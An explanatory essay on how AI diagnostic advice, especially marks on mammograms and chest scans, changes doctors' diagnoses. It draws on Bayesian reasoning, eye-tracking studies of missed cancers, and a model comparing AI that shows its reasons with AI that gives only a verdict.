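# When an AI can persuade a doctor to revise a diagnosis: AI as complement to and substitute for clinical judgement

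## Background: diagnosis, advice and two ways to miss a disease

An AI program for diagnosis takes in a patient's scan or record and returns a judgement about whether a disease is present. When the program only advises and a doctor decides, its accuracy helps the patient only if the doctor acts on the advice. Doctors may already have an opinion, and sometimes the advice conflicts with it. When do they then change their diagnosis, and when should they? The answers bear on whether AI is a complement to doctors' judgement, making skilled doctors more valuable, or a substitute for it, making their skill matter less.

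One example can serve for most of the discussion. A radiologist, a doctor who reads medical images, looks at a screening mammogram (a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms) and judges it clear. An AI program marks a spot on the same image as suspicious. The radiologist can keep the original reading or recall the woman for more tests.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a radiologist read a 44-year-old woman's mammogram as normal on a busy day. Detection software then marked an asymmetry with tiny specks of calcium in the upper right breast and put the likelihood of cancer there at 38%. Her mammogram from the year before showed a small row of specks in the same place, which nobody had described. A biopsy confirmed a high-grade invasive cancer. Teaching cases like this one tend to be those where the software was right,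 so it doesn't show how often the software is right.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, divide a diagnosis made with AI advice into three steps. The doctor makes an *initial diagnosis* alone, the AI gives a *recommendation*, and the doctor then makes a *final diagnosis*. *Persuasion* occurs when the doctor drops the initial diagnosis for the one the AI recommends, whether or not the new diagnosis is correct. For example, a radiologist who recalls a woman because of the AI's mark has been persuaded, whether the woman is healthy or has a tumour.

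### How far a second opinion should move the first

Two numbers describe how good a reader is, human or machine. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears. To get from these to the chance that a particular woman has cancer takes Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

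The likelihood ratio of a result is its rate among the sick divided by its rate among the healthy. This is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a flag and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a clear reading.

*What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that cancer is present in roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of American screening cases and that radiologists send about 10% of mammograms for follow-up. Mammogram readers miss 10% to 20% of breast cancers, a rate that *Satisfaction of search* describes as essentially unchanged since the early 1990s. A realistic example is therefore a prevalence of 0.5%, with a radiologist and an AI that each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

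Before anyone reads the image, the odds of cancer are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. The radiologist's clear reading multiplies them by 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, lowering them to roughly 1 to 900. The AI's mark multiplies them by 0.80/0.10, or 8, raising them to about 1 to 112. The woman's chance of cancer is now just under 0.9%.

The two opinions do not cancel, even though the readers are equally good. A flag multiplies the odds by 8 and a clear reading only divides them by 4.5, so the woman ends up with nearly twice the average risk. Screening acts on probabilities well below 50%, so the radiologist shouldn't ignore the AI just because cancer is unlikely. With these figures, a woman whom the radiologist recalls without any AI has on average about a 4% chance of cancer, and the other 96% go through anxiety and extra tests so that those few cancers can be found. Whether a 0.9% chance justifies a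 recall depends on how one weighs a missed tumour against that anxiety and testing, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

The multiplication also assumes that, among women with cancer and separately among women without it, the AI's result does not depend on the radiologist's. This may well be false when both read the same image. Among the readers Wolfe and colleagues tested, accuracy varied far more with the image than with the person, and a radiologist and a program could easily both miss a tumour hidden in dense tissue. In that case, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice.

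The calculation also treats every clear reading alike, whether the radiologist studied the marked spot and dismissed it or never looked there.

### Not seen, or seen and misjudged

Radiologists have long distinguished between perceptual and interpretive errors. In a *perceptual error*, the reader does not notice an abnormality that is visible on the image. In an *interpretive error*, which some writers call a cognitive error, the reader notices the abnormality but misjudges it.

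The woman whose cancer was missed on a busy day seems to have been harmed by a perceptual error. Chotai and colleagues also describe an interpretive error. In 2015 a radiologist saw calcium specks across part of a 43-year-old woman's right breast and judged them benign. Five years later a different radiologist found that the specks had slowly multiplied and thought their shape was suspicious. After further imaging, a biopsy and surgery, pathologists found 4.5 cm of ductal carcinoma in situ, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts. Software that only marked the specks in 2015 would not have helped, because the radiologist had already seen them. Li and colleagues base their theory of persuasion on a similar distinction, between an AI that detects something the doctor missed and one that weighs the same findings differently.

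In the late 1940s, the radiologist L. H. Garland began to show that experienced readers overlook visible abnormalities. Until then, according to *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026), the profession had mostly blamed discrepancies on ignorance, negligence or poor images. Error rates depend heavily on the mix of films. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% on films that contain an abnormality, measured against a panel of experts, and about 4% in ordinary practice, which also includes normal films. Burti and colleagues caution that a discrepancy between two readings does not by itself establish an error, which matters when a doctor and an AI disagree. Someone has to establish the truth by other means, such as a biopsy, and even two readers who agree can make the same mistake.

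Reviewers tell perceptual misses from interpretive ones mostly in retrospect. After a woman is diagnosed with cancer, they check her earlier images to see whether the tumour was already visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* repeats the standard estimate from the radiology literature that 60–80% of errors are perceptual and 20–40% cognitive.

Hindsight makes this method less reliable. About a third of newly diagnosed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier mammograms, according to *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, but reviewers who know that a cancer was later diagnosed look harder than anyone does in routine screening. In *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, the reviewers labelled 19% of the tumours on such images "clearly visible", and 12% when they judged without clinical information.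 Visibility also shows only that the first reader could have seen the tumour, not whether they did. Chotai and colleagues class cancers that were visible on earlier images as true perceptual errors, but this doesn't follow, because their own patient from 2015 had visible specks that her radiologist did see.

Eye tracking gets closer to the reader. A camera records where the eyes rest and for how long. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used the technique on clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be tumours, and sorted the misses by what the eyes had done:

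- In a *search error* the eyes never landed on the nodule.
- In a *recognition error* they landed on it for less than 480 milliseconds and moved on, as if nothing had registered.
- In a *decision error* they stayed longer, so the spot had evidently caught the reader's attention, and the reader still did not report it.

Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, give the result as about 30% search, 25% recognition and 45% decision errors.

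Wu and Wolfe and the later mammogram paper both recount an experiment that produced an extreme case of recognition error. Twenty-four radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the last scan had a picture of a gorilla in it. Twenty of them missed the gorilla, even though their eyes had rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

For mammograms, the most useful data come from Wolfe and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of 17 readers at a radiology conference, six of them breast specialists. The readers viewed 80 images, 60 with a cancerous mass, and clicked on whatever looked like a tumour. Of the masses they missed, 34% were search errors, 27% recognition errors and 39% decision errors. Some of these misses are an artefact of the set-up, because a click on the wrong spot ended the trial before the reader could find the real mass. When the reader clicked on nothing, the split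 was 25%, 25% and 50%. Krupinski found the same split in 1996, with three experts who missed only eight cancers between them.

Search and recognition errors are both failures to see, and *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* counts both as perceptual. Together they make up between 50% and 61% of errors in the mammogram data, near or below the bottom of the 60–80% range from retrospective reviews. The most likely explanation is that a reviewer working from an old report cannot tell when the first reader stared at a spot for two seconds and dismissed it without mentioning it, so the reviewer counts the miss as perceptual.

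A reasonable estimate for flat mammograms is that slightly more than half of missed cancers are perceptual errors and the rest are interpretive. The estimate is imprecise, partly because three quarters of the test images had a cancer in them, against one in two hundred or fewer in real screening, and the readers saw single views at reduced resolution on a laptop. The cut-off is also arbitrary, although it does not affect which misses count as search errors. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single threshold will misclassify some misses. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports the same 30/25/45 split for lung nodules with a cut-off of 600 milliseconds instead of 480.

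The shares of search and decision errors also vary with the type of image. A CT scan is a stack of slices, so it has far more to look at than a flat X-ray, but what the reader sees is less ambiguous. Wu and Wolfe suspect that this shifts errors from decision towards search. Some radiologists ("drillers") keep their eyes on one region and scroll quickly through the stack, while others ("scanners") look around each slice and scroll slowly. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that search errors were 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers, so an AI that points things out has more to offer scanners.

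### Three meanings of "complement"

Economists call two things complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable. In writing about AI and experts, the words have at least three meanings, and people do not always keep them separate.

**Complementary skills.** Li and colleagues ask what a better AI does to the payoff from a better doctor. Write $Q(d,a)$ for the accuracy of the final diagnosis when the doctor has skill $d$ and the AI has skill $a$. For a better doctor $d'$ and a better AI $a'$, the skills are complements if

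$$Q(d',a') - Q(d,a') > Q(d',a) - Q(d,a)$$

and substitutes if the inequality runs the other way. This is the meaning to attach to the bare words "complement" and "substitute".

**Complementary information.** Here the comparison is between having a source of information and not having it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal $S$ as the largest cut in expected loss that anyone could get by using it:

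$$v(S) = L_0 - \min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}\,[L(Y,\delta(S))]$$

Here $Y$ is the truth about the patient, $\delta$ is a rule that turns the signal into a decision, $L$ is the loss from that decision, and $L_0$ is the expected loss of the best decision without any signal. Let $H$ be what the human knows and $A$ the AI's output. The two are complements if $v(A,H) > v(A) + v(H)$ and substitutes if the inequality is reversed. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) use a stricter definition, under which two signals are complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem.

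**Complementary performance** means that the doctor and the AI together do better than either alone. People usually hope for this when they combine the two.

An example from Amin and colleagues, with error counts added here, shows how these can differ. A disease affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, independently. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two flags raise it to 83.1%. Suppose the doctor treats only when disease is more likely than not, and each untreated sick person and each needless treatment counts as one error. Among 100,000 people, 100 are sick, so without information the doctor treats nobody and makes 100 errors. With only one source of flags, the doctor still treats nobody, because 6.5% is too low to act on, so $v(H)$ and $v(A)$ are both zero. With both sources, the doctor treats 49 sick people and 10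 healthy ones, and the errors fall to 61, so both the information and the performance are complementary.

If each missed patient counts as much as 99 needless treatments, the bar for action falls to 1%, which is closer to the bar for a recall than for surgery. One flag is then enough to act on. Each reader alone saves 5,931 units of loss and the two together save 7,021, far less than the sum. The two readers were complements at the higher bar but are substitutes at this one, so by the strict standard of Börgers and colleagues they are neither.

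If the AI in the first version has a false-positive rate of 0.05% instead of 1%, its flag is good enough to act on alone. Doing so leaves 80 errors, and adding the doctor's reading reduces them to 51.5. The information is still complementary, since the AI alone prevents 20 errors, the doctor alone prevents none, and the two together prevent 48.5. But the better AI has made the doctor's skill less valuable, because adding the doctor's reading now prevents 28.5 errors, down from 39.

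Good information also doesn't guarantee good performance. The value $v$ assumes that whoever holds the signals uses them perfectly. In the original example, a doctor who treated everyone flagged by either reader would treat nearly 2,000 healthy people and do about twenty times worse than with no information.

A doctor and an AI can have substitutable information and still perform better together than either does alone. Suppose each measures the width of a tumour, their errors are independent, and the loss is the squared error of the final estimate. If the width has a variance of 1 before any measurement and each measurement has an error variance of 1, one measurement cuts the expected loss from 1 to 1/2 and two cut it to 1/3. The information is substitutable because the two measurements together reduce the loss by 2/3, less than the sum of their separate reductions of 1/2 each. The performance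 is complementary because the loss with both measurements is smaller than with either alone. Amin and colleagues prove that a doctor who combines the two sources perfectly never does worse with the AI than without it, however much the sources overlap.

An AI's skill can complement a doctor's even when the doctor should leave the diagnosis to the AI. Suppose a doctor must notice a cancer and then judge it correctly to catch it. The doctor notices 60% of cancers and judges 70% of those correctly, and so catches 42%. If an AI marks 90% of cancers, including all those the doctor notices, the doctor catches 63%. Training that raises the doctor's judgement from 70% to 80% adds 6 percentage points without the marks and 9 with them, so the AI's ability to notice cancers complements the doctor's judgement. But if the AI also correctly judges 90% of the cancers it marks, it catches 81% alone, more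 than a doctor who uses its marks but ignores its verdicts.

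## Evidence on help with seeing and help with judging

Suppose two radiologists both read the example mammogram as clear. One never looked at the spot that the AI then marks, while the other studied it and decided it was harmless. Li and colleagues predict that the mark will persuade the first radiologist but may well fail to persuade the second.

Their prediction comes from a mathematical model of a doctor who combines the AI's advice with her own reading by Bayes' rule. In this model, a doctor who has called a patient healthy and can see the AI's reasons always changes the diagnosis if the AI has detected something the doctor missed (an attention difference). If the two instead weigh the findings differently (a comprehension difference), the doctor changes the diagnosis only if the doctor's own skill at interpretation is low enough.

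No study appears to have directly separated the two kinds of disagreement, so the available evidence is indirect. A researcher would have to track a radiologist's eyes during the initial reading, show the AI's marks afterwards, and compare how often the radiologist accepts marks on spots they never looked at with how often they accept marks on spots they had already stared at. Two groups have recently tracked the eyes of radiologists working with AI, but both compared readings with AI to readings without it and did not follow individual disagreements from the initial diagnosis to the final one.

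### One hospital, three departments

Li and colleagues cite a field study in support of their prediction. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI program:

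- Chest radiologists looked for lung cancer on CT scans, and the program circled possible nodules.
- Breast radiologists read mammograms, and the program put a small symbol on each spot it classed as malignant.
- Paediatric radiologists estimated "bone age", a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, from an X-ray of the hand. The program gave an age in years and months and marked nothing.

In all three departments, the radiologists formed an opinion before opening the AI's result. The result came without reasons, and it differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases Lebovitz and colleagues observed.

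The chest radiologists investigated these disagreements by zooming in on the circled area, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and pulling up old scans, and they regularly changed their diagnosis as a result. One radiologist got three circles he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another saw at once that two circles were on bits of bone that can look like nodules. When the program failed to load, a radiologist put the case aside and phoned a technician before reluctantly reporting without the program.

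The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They each read more than 100 patients' images a day, spending under three minutes per patient. Many marks fell on scars or calcium specks they had already judged harmless. One radiologist could not see how the specks the program marked differed from the ones it did not mark.

The paediatric radiologists rarely changed their estimates either. In one case, a radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the program put it close to 10. She looked again at the same X-ray and textbook pictures, found nothing new, and kept her estimate.

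Li and colleagues argue that the chest and breast departments differed because lung cancer diagnosis is mostly about spotting the nodule, so disagreements come from overlooked evidence, whereas breast imaging depends more on interpretation. The field notes partly support this. The chest radiologists worried most about whether they had found every nodule, and had fairly explicit rules for judging the ones they found, such as a size limit of 5 mm. The breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality they could see was malignant.

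Still, this only weakly supports the prediction. The breast and chest programs gave the same kind of help, marking places on an image. The breast radiologists also feared overlooking cancers, and one said that finding a faint one was like looking for a snowball in a snowstorm. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed. The 14 radiologists who reviewed them often described them as hard to see, so disagreements about mammograms can also be about seeing.

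The theory also does not match the case, because its prediction concerns an interpretable AI, one that shows both its findings and how it weighs them. Li and colleagues say that a program that flags abnormalities without showing how much weight it gives each one may still be uninterpretable to a radiologist. By that standard, none of the hospital's three programs was interpretable.

The bone-age department arguably fits the prediction better than the breast department. Nothing on a hand X-ray is hidden, so a disagreement about bone age is almost entirely about how to weigh visible features, and the radiologists did resist the program's answers. But they had other reasons to resist. Although they had welcomed the program, they saw the task as straightforward and were fairly certain of their estimates until its answer differed from theirs. They also worked in whole years and struggled to make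 sense of an answer like "11 years 8 months".

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three explanations for the difference between departments: whether the AI reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich the images were. A radiologist has many ways to examine a disputed spot on a CT scan but very few on a single X-ray. The field study covered only three departments, which differed in all of these respects, so it can't show which mattered most. It also doesn't establish that the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the program, because the researchers did not have full information on what later happened to the patients.

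### How often a mark persuades

Radiologists in German breast screening were much more willing to accept marks on mammograms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The radiologists could choose to use an AI program with a "safety net". With this feature, the radiologist first reads the mammogram without any marks. If the radiologist calls it clear but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. This is almost exactly the situation in the running example.

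Alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations, and the radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%. A case that a radiologist considers suspicious goes to a conference of at least three radiologists. Among the women whose alerts were accepted, 541 were recalled, and 204 of those (38%) had cancer, compared with about 14% of all women recalled in the group screened with AI. Some of the 204 cancers would have been found anyway, because a second radiologist also reads every mammogram in the German programme.

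So at least 9% of the women with an alert had cancer, ten times the 0.9% in the earlier calculation for an AI mark after a clear reading. Raising the odds from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of around 90, compared with the 8 assumed in that calculation. The German alert can be this informative because it appears only on the 1.5% of examinations that the AI rates most suspicious. The German radiologists accepted about half the marks, while those in the American breast department accepted hardly any, even though both groups were reading breast images and received the same kind of help. This difference is hard to explain by saying that breast imaging is about interpretation.

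People reading X-rays sometimes dismiss a computer's mark even when it is correct. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, from 2012, reports that six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct computer marks on lung nodules, or 17%. Of those 32 marks, 25 were on nodules of low or very low visibility. Three readers missed one such nodule when they read the X-ray unaided. After the computer marked it, two of them accepted the mark, but the third still rejected it.

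Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found something similar in a small pilot of simulated computer-aided detection (CAD) with three radiologists. They drew boxes on chest X-rays and told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI. On 96 X-rays, the box was correctly placed around a nodule or mass. The radiologists got 70%, 82% and 64% of these cases right without boxes, and 83%, 99% and 85% with them. Even with the boxes, two of the three still got about one in six or seven of these cases wrong. The radiologist who scored 99% also accepted two thirds of the false boxes on healthy lungs, while the other two accepted one in twelve, so the high score may owe more to trust in the boxes than to better vision.

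Li and colleagues can say "always" because they assume that neither the doctor nor the AI ever detects a finding that isn't there. They show that the result still holds if false findings are rare enough. In practice, false marks can outnumber true ones. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a commercial program marked the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and 304 of its 420 marks were false. The false share would be larger in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer.

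When most of an AI's marks are false, a radiologist has to judge each one, so help with seeing also demands interpretation. How well radiologists interpret the marks seems to depend on the finding. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, four radiologists gave a second reading with the AI's marks in view. They correctly overruled the AI on 63% of benign large calcifications (29 of 46), 46% of benign tiny ones (81 of 177) and only 21% of benign masses (9 of 42). Large, chunky calcifications are easy to recognise as harmless, so radiologists give a mark on one little weight. A harmless mass is harder to dismiss. They also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks. The radiologists saw the marks from the start and had no initial diagnosis to revise, so these figures measure agreement with the AI, not persuasion.

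Eye movements give some idea of what a mark changes. In the pilot by Matsumoto and colleagues, the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner when it had a box around it and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it, which looks like help with both searching and deciding. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, however, their eyes reached the cancer no sooner (after 3.8 seconds, against 3.4 without it), but spent 5.4 seconds there instead of 4.4. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the reader always rates a cancer as more suspicious than a healthy breast and 0.5 is guessing.

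The mammogram readers seem to have benefited mainly after their eyes had found the spot. That would make sense if many missed breast cancers are decision errors, as eye-tracking studies of unaided readers suggest. It would also mean that a mark can help with judging, because it tells the radiologist that the program has flagged the spot as suspicious. The program Gommers and colleagues used also gave each region a suspicion score from 1 to 100. But the timings are averages that include many cancers the radiologists would have found without help, so they could easily hide a large benefit on the few cancers that a reader would otherwise never have looked at.

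### Tools that mark and tools that recommend

Makers of medical AI distinguish between detection and classification. In colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, a detection tool marks a possible polyp on the screen, and a classification tool assesses whether a polyp already in view is likely to be dangerous. If Li and colleagues are right, doctors are likely to accept a detection tool's output more readily than a classification tool's.

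Many products help with both seeing and judging. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, studied a program that labels an X-ray as showing a definite fracture, a possible fracture or none, and returns an annotated copy of the image. Seeing a fracture comes close to diagnosing it, so this should be a favourable case for AI advice.

The study took place out of hours in a German university hospital, where junior surgeons with three months to four years of experience read the X-rays. They could use the program on alternate days. The next morning at least two paediatric radiologists checked every image, and the hospital called the child back if the first reading needed correcting. Such corrections were necessary in 15 of 262 cases with AI (5.7%) and 35 of 405 without it (8.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.66, with a 95% confidence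 interval from 0.37 to 1.19, so the result is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. A trial would need roughly 1,200 children in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size. Corrections changed the treatment in one case with AI and eight without it, and that difference wasn't significant either.

The surgeons were right in 93.9% of cases with the AI and 91.1% without it, while the AI alone was right in 95.1%. Deffaa and colleagues did not record what the surgeons thought before they saw the AI's output, so nobody knows how often it changed a surgeon's mind, or whether the surgeons did better because it pointed out fractures they had missed.

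A different set-up comes closer to isolating findings that a doctor overlooked. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a system that uses AI to look for findings missing from the radiologist's report. It does not flag a nodule that the radiologist reported but wrongly called benign. Its alerts are therefore mostly about things the radiologist did not see, although some may be about spots the radiologist noticed, dismissed and left out of the report.

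Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested what marking the abnormality on an X-ray adds to written advice. They asked 222 doctors (radiologists and specialists in internal or emergency medicine) to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Every case came with written advice that named the findings and the diagnosis. Sometimes the X-ray also had a mark showing where the abnormality was.

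The marks improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4%, which could have been chance, although the marks seem to have helped them a good deal on the hardest case too. The written advice already said what was there, so the marks only added where to look. That was apparently enough to help doctors with less training in reading X-rays, perhaps because they could then check the claim themselves. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether marks also help doctors to reject bad advice. The doctors also saw the advice before they made any diagnosis, so the experiment measured their final accuracy and not whether the advice persuaded them to change their minds.

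The study that comes closest to comparing help with noticing and help with judging is from emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians, who worked individually online. They listened to 12 simulated reports about injured children and decided, against a countdown, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In three cases they had no help. In three others, a screen listed the vital signs and injuries as they were reported and highlighted anything abnormal. In the remaining six, the screen also gave a recommendation, and a quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

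The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the collected information as with no help (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98), and 1.80 times as high when a recommendation followed the information (1.21 to 2.70). Only the second increase was statistically significant. However, the two kinds of help did not differ significantly from each other, and the timing of the answers suggests that the recommendations contributed little to the improvement. The apparently larger effect of help with judging is therefore only weak evidence against Li and colleagues' prediction that doctors accept help with noticing more readily.

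Many participants settled on an answer while the voice was still speaking, before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were correct 64% of the time in the cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in the cases that showed only collected information, even though the two screens worked identically up to that point. The early answers exclude people who later switched, but too few people switched to explain the gap. Mastrianni and colleagues also did not find that correct recommendations led to more accurate decisions than wrong ones.

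Their counts of switched answers are more useful here because they measure persuasion. In 66 instances, a correct recommendation appeared after the participant had chosen a wrong answer, and the participant switched in 15 of them. In another 31, a wrong recommendation contradicted a correct answer, and the participant switched in two. Altogether, the recommendations persuaded participants in 17 of 97 disagreements, or 18%. Both sides had the same facts about the patient, so these were mostly disagreements about what the facts meant, although a participant may have missed something the voice said.

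This 18% is lower than the 48% of alerts that radiologists accepted in German breast screening, a difference in the direction that Li and colleagues predict. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the clinicians had about 30 seconds after the recommendation appeared and knew nothing about how the AI worked, while the radiologists could take as long as they liked and had chosen to use the program.

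### Accuracy, checking and the cost of a mistake

Doctors might accept marks more readily than verdicts for reasons unrelated to seeing and judging. The tools that mark things may simply be more accurate. The contrast between the two breast programmes is the best evidence for this explanation. A German radiologist saw an alert only when the AI was very suspicious, and at least one in eleven alerts was right. The American radiologists had learnt over several years that most marks were on something harmless. The German software was also newer, so it is hard to separate the effect of better technology from the effect of showing fewer marks. Either way, a rational doctor should accept a reliable mark and ignore an unreliable one, whatever kind of mistake it is meant to correct.

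The timings don't consistently support another possible explanation, that marks are quicker to check. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, readers of CT scans in Japan were 14 seconds faster per case with AI. The radiologists in the chest X-ray pilot were about 5 seconds slower with the boxes, and the mammogram readers whose eyes Gommers and colleagues tracked took about the same time with or without AI. In Germany, the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations in the safety-net category and 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified, yet the radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts.

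How much a doctor can learn by checking may matter more than how long the check takes. A chest radiologist who doubts a spot the AI has circled on a CT scan can follow it through the slices to see whether it continues as a blood vessel or stops abruptly like a nodule. The paediatric radiologist who doubted the AI's bone age estimate could only look at the same X-ray again. This difference would explain the results in the American hospital's chest and paediatric departments without reference to attention. It explains the breast department less well, because radiologists there could zoom in and consult earlier images but usually didn't. Their workload was probably part of the reason.

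The consequences of a mistake could explain a good deal, but this explanation has the least evidence because none of these studies varied them. A chest radiologist who accepts a circle adds a nodule to a list and can still call it benign. A German radiologist who accepts an alert sends the case to colleagues, who decided against a recall about half the time. Accepting a mark in the American breast department more often meant calling a healthy woman back for tests, and accepting a recommendation in the trauma experiment could mean brain surgery on a child. In these examples, doctors accepted the AI's advice most readily when doing so committed them to the least.

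## When the reasons are hidden, and what explanations do

Many diagnostic programs, including the three at the American hospital, return a mark or a verdict without explaining how they reached it. A doctor who disagrees has to guess whether the program found something the doctor overlooked or weighed the same findings differently.

Li and colleagues show that a rational doctor will sometimes follow advice from an AI without reasons, even when the same doctor would have rejected that advice had the reasons been given.

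### Guessing why the AI disagrees

In a simplified example, a mammogram can show two findings, a mass and a cluster of calcium specks. Only one of them matters for this patient, who has cancer if and only if it is present. The radiologist's attention skill is her chance of noticing a finding that is there. Her comprehension skill is her chance of being right about which finding matters. The AI also has both skills, and neither she nor the AI ever detects a finding that isn't there.

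The radiologist has seen specks but no mass. She thinks the mass is what matters, so her initial diagnosis is that the patient is healthy. The AI then says the patient has cancer. It could have two reasons:

- The AI found a mass that the radiologist missed (an attention difference). The patient then has both findings, so she has cancer whichever one matters.
- The AI found no mass either, but it saw the specks and treats them as the finding that matters (a comprehension difference). Whether the patient has cancer then depends mainly on which reader is right about the specks.

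If the AI shows its reasons, the radiologist knows which of these has happened. A mass always persuades her, but the specks alone persuade her only if her comprehension skill is below a threshold, $p_I$ (I for "interpretable"). With the skill levels in one of Li and colleagues' examples, $p_I$ is about 0.79. If her comprehension skill is 0.82, just above the threshold, she puts the chance of cancer at about 46% and keeps her diagnosis, because in the model she picks whichever diagnosis is more likely. Real screening acts on much lower probabilities, which would change the numbers but not the reasoning.

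If the AI shows only its verdict, she has to average over the two possible reasons:

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{verdict}) = w \cdot P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{attention difference}) + (1-w) \cdot P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{comprehension difference})$$

Here $w$ is the probability, given everything the radiologist knows, that the AI has found something she missed. In her case the first probability on the right is 100% and the second is 46%. Their weighted average is about 54%, so $w$ is about 15%. A chance of roughly one in seven that she has overlooked a mass is therefore enough to raise her estimate above 50%, and she changes her diagnosis.

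Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect. It raises the threshold below which the AI persuades her, from 0.79 to about 0.85, written $p_U$, with U for "uninterpretable". But averaging can also make the AI less persuasive. A radiologist with a comprehension skill of 0.9 would change her diagnosis if she knew that the AI had found a mass. Given only the verdict, she thinks it more likely that the AI is giving the specks too much weight, so she ignores the verdict.

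| Radiologist's comprehension skill | AI shows its reasons | AI shows only its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.79 | Always changes her diagnosis | Always changes her diagnosis |
| Between 0.79 and 0.85 | Changes it only if the AI found a mass | Always changes her diagnosis |
| Above 0.85 | Changes it only if the AI found a mass | Never changes her diagnosis |

Hiding the reasons therefore makes the AI more persuasive to radiologists in the middle row and less persuasive to those in the bottom row.

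The width of the middle row depends on $w$, which in turn depends on the radiologist's own skills (the attribution effect). A radiologist who overlooks a lot has more reason to suspect that the AI has found something they missed. If the radiologist notices only half of the findings present, $p_U$ rises to about 0.94, and a bare verdict persuades all but the very best interpreters.

Good comprehension raises $w$ too. A radiologist who is usually right about what matters expects a competent AI to agree with her about it, so a disagreement is more likely to mean that she missed something. She is still harder to persuade overall, because she is more confident that the specks are irrelevant.

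Whether the radiologist accepts the AI's verdict depends on how skilled she believes she is. If she misses half of all findings but thinks she misses very few, she will reject verdicts that she should accept.

### Why more persuasion can mean worse diagnoses

If the radiologist with a comprehension skill of 0.82 is in this position for 1,000 patients and sees only the AI's verdicts, she changes her diagnosis every time and is right for 535 of them. If she also sees the reasons, she learns that the AI has found a mass in about 145 patients. She changes her diagnosis for those and is right every time. She keeps it for the other 855 and is right for 465. That makes 610 correct diagnoses in total, so she does better with the reasons even though the AI persuades her far less often.

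A doctor who reasons perfectly and cares only about accuracy can always ignore the AI's reasons and go by its verdict. Seeing the reasons therefore can't make her diagnoses worse on average, and it will often make them better.

Li and colleagues point out that seeing the AI's findings can also help when the doctor and the AI agree. Suppose the radiologist again sees specks but no mass, and thinks the mass is what matters. The AI detects the mass but not the specks, and treats the specks as what matters. Each concludes that the patient is healthy. If the radiologist sees only the AI's verdict, the agreement reassures her. If she also sees its findings, she learns that the patient has both a mass and specks, and so must have cancer. A study that counted only how often an AI changes doctors' minds after a disagreement would miss this benefit.

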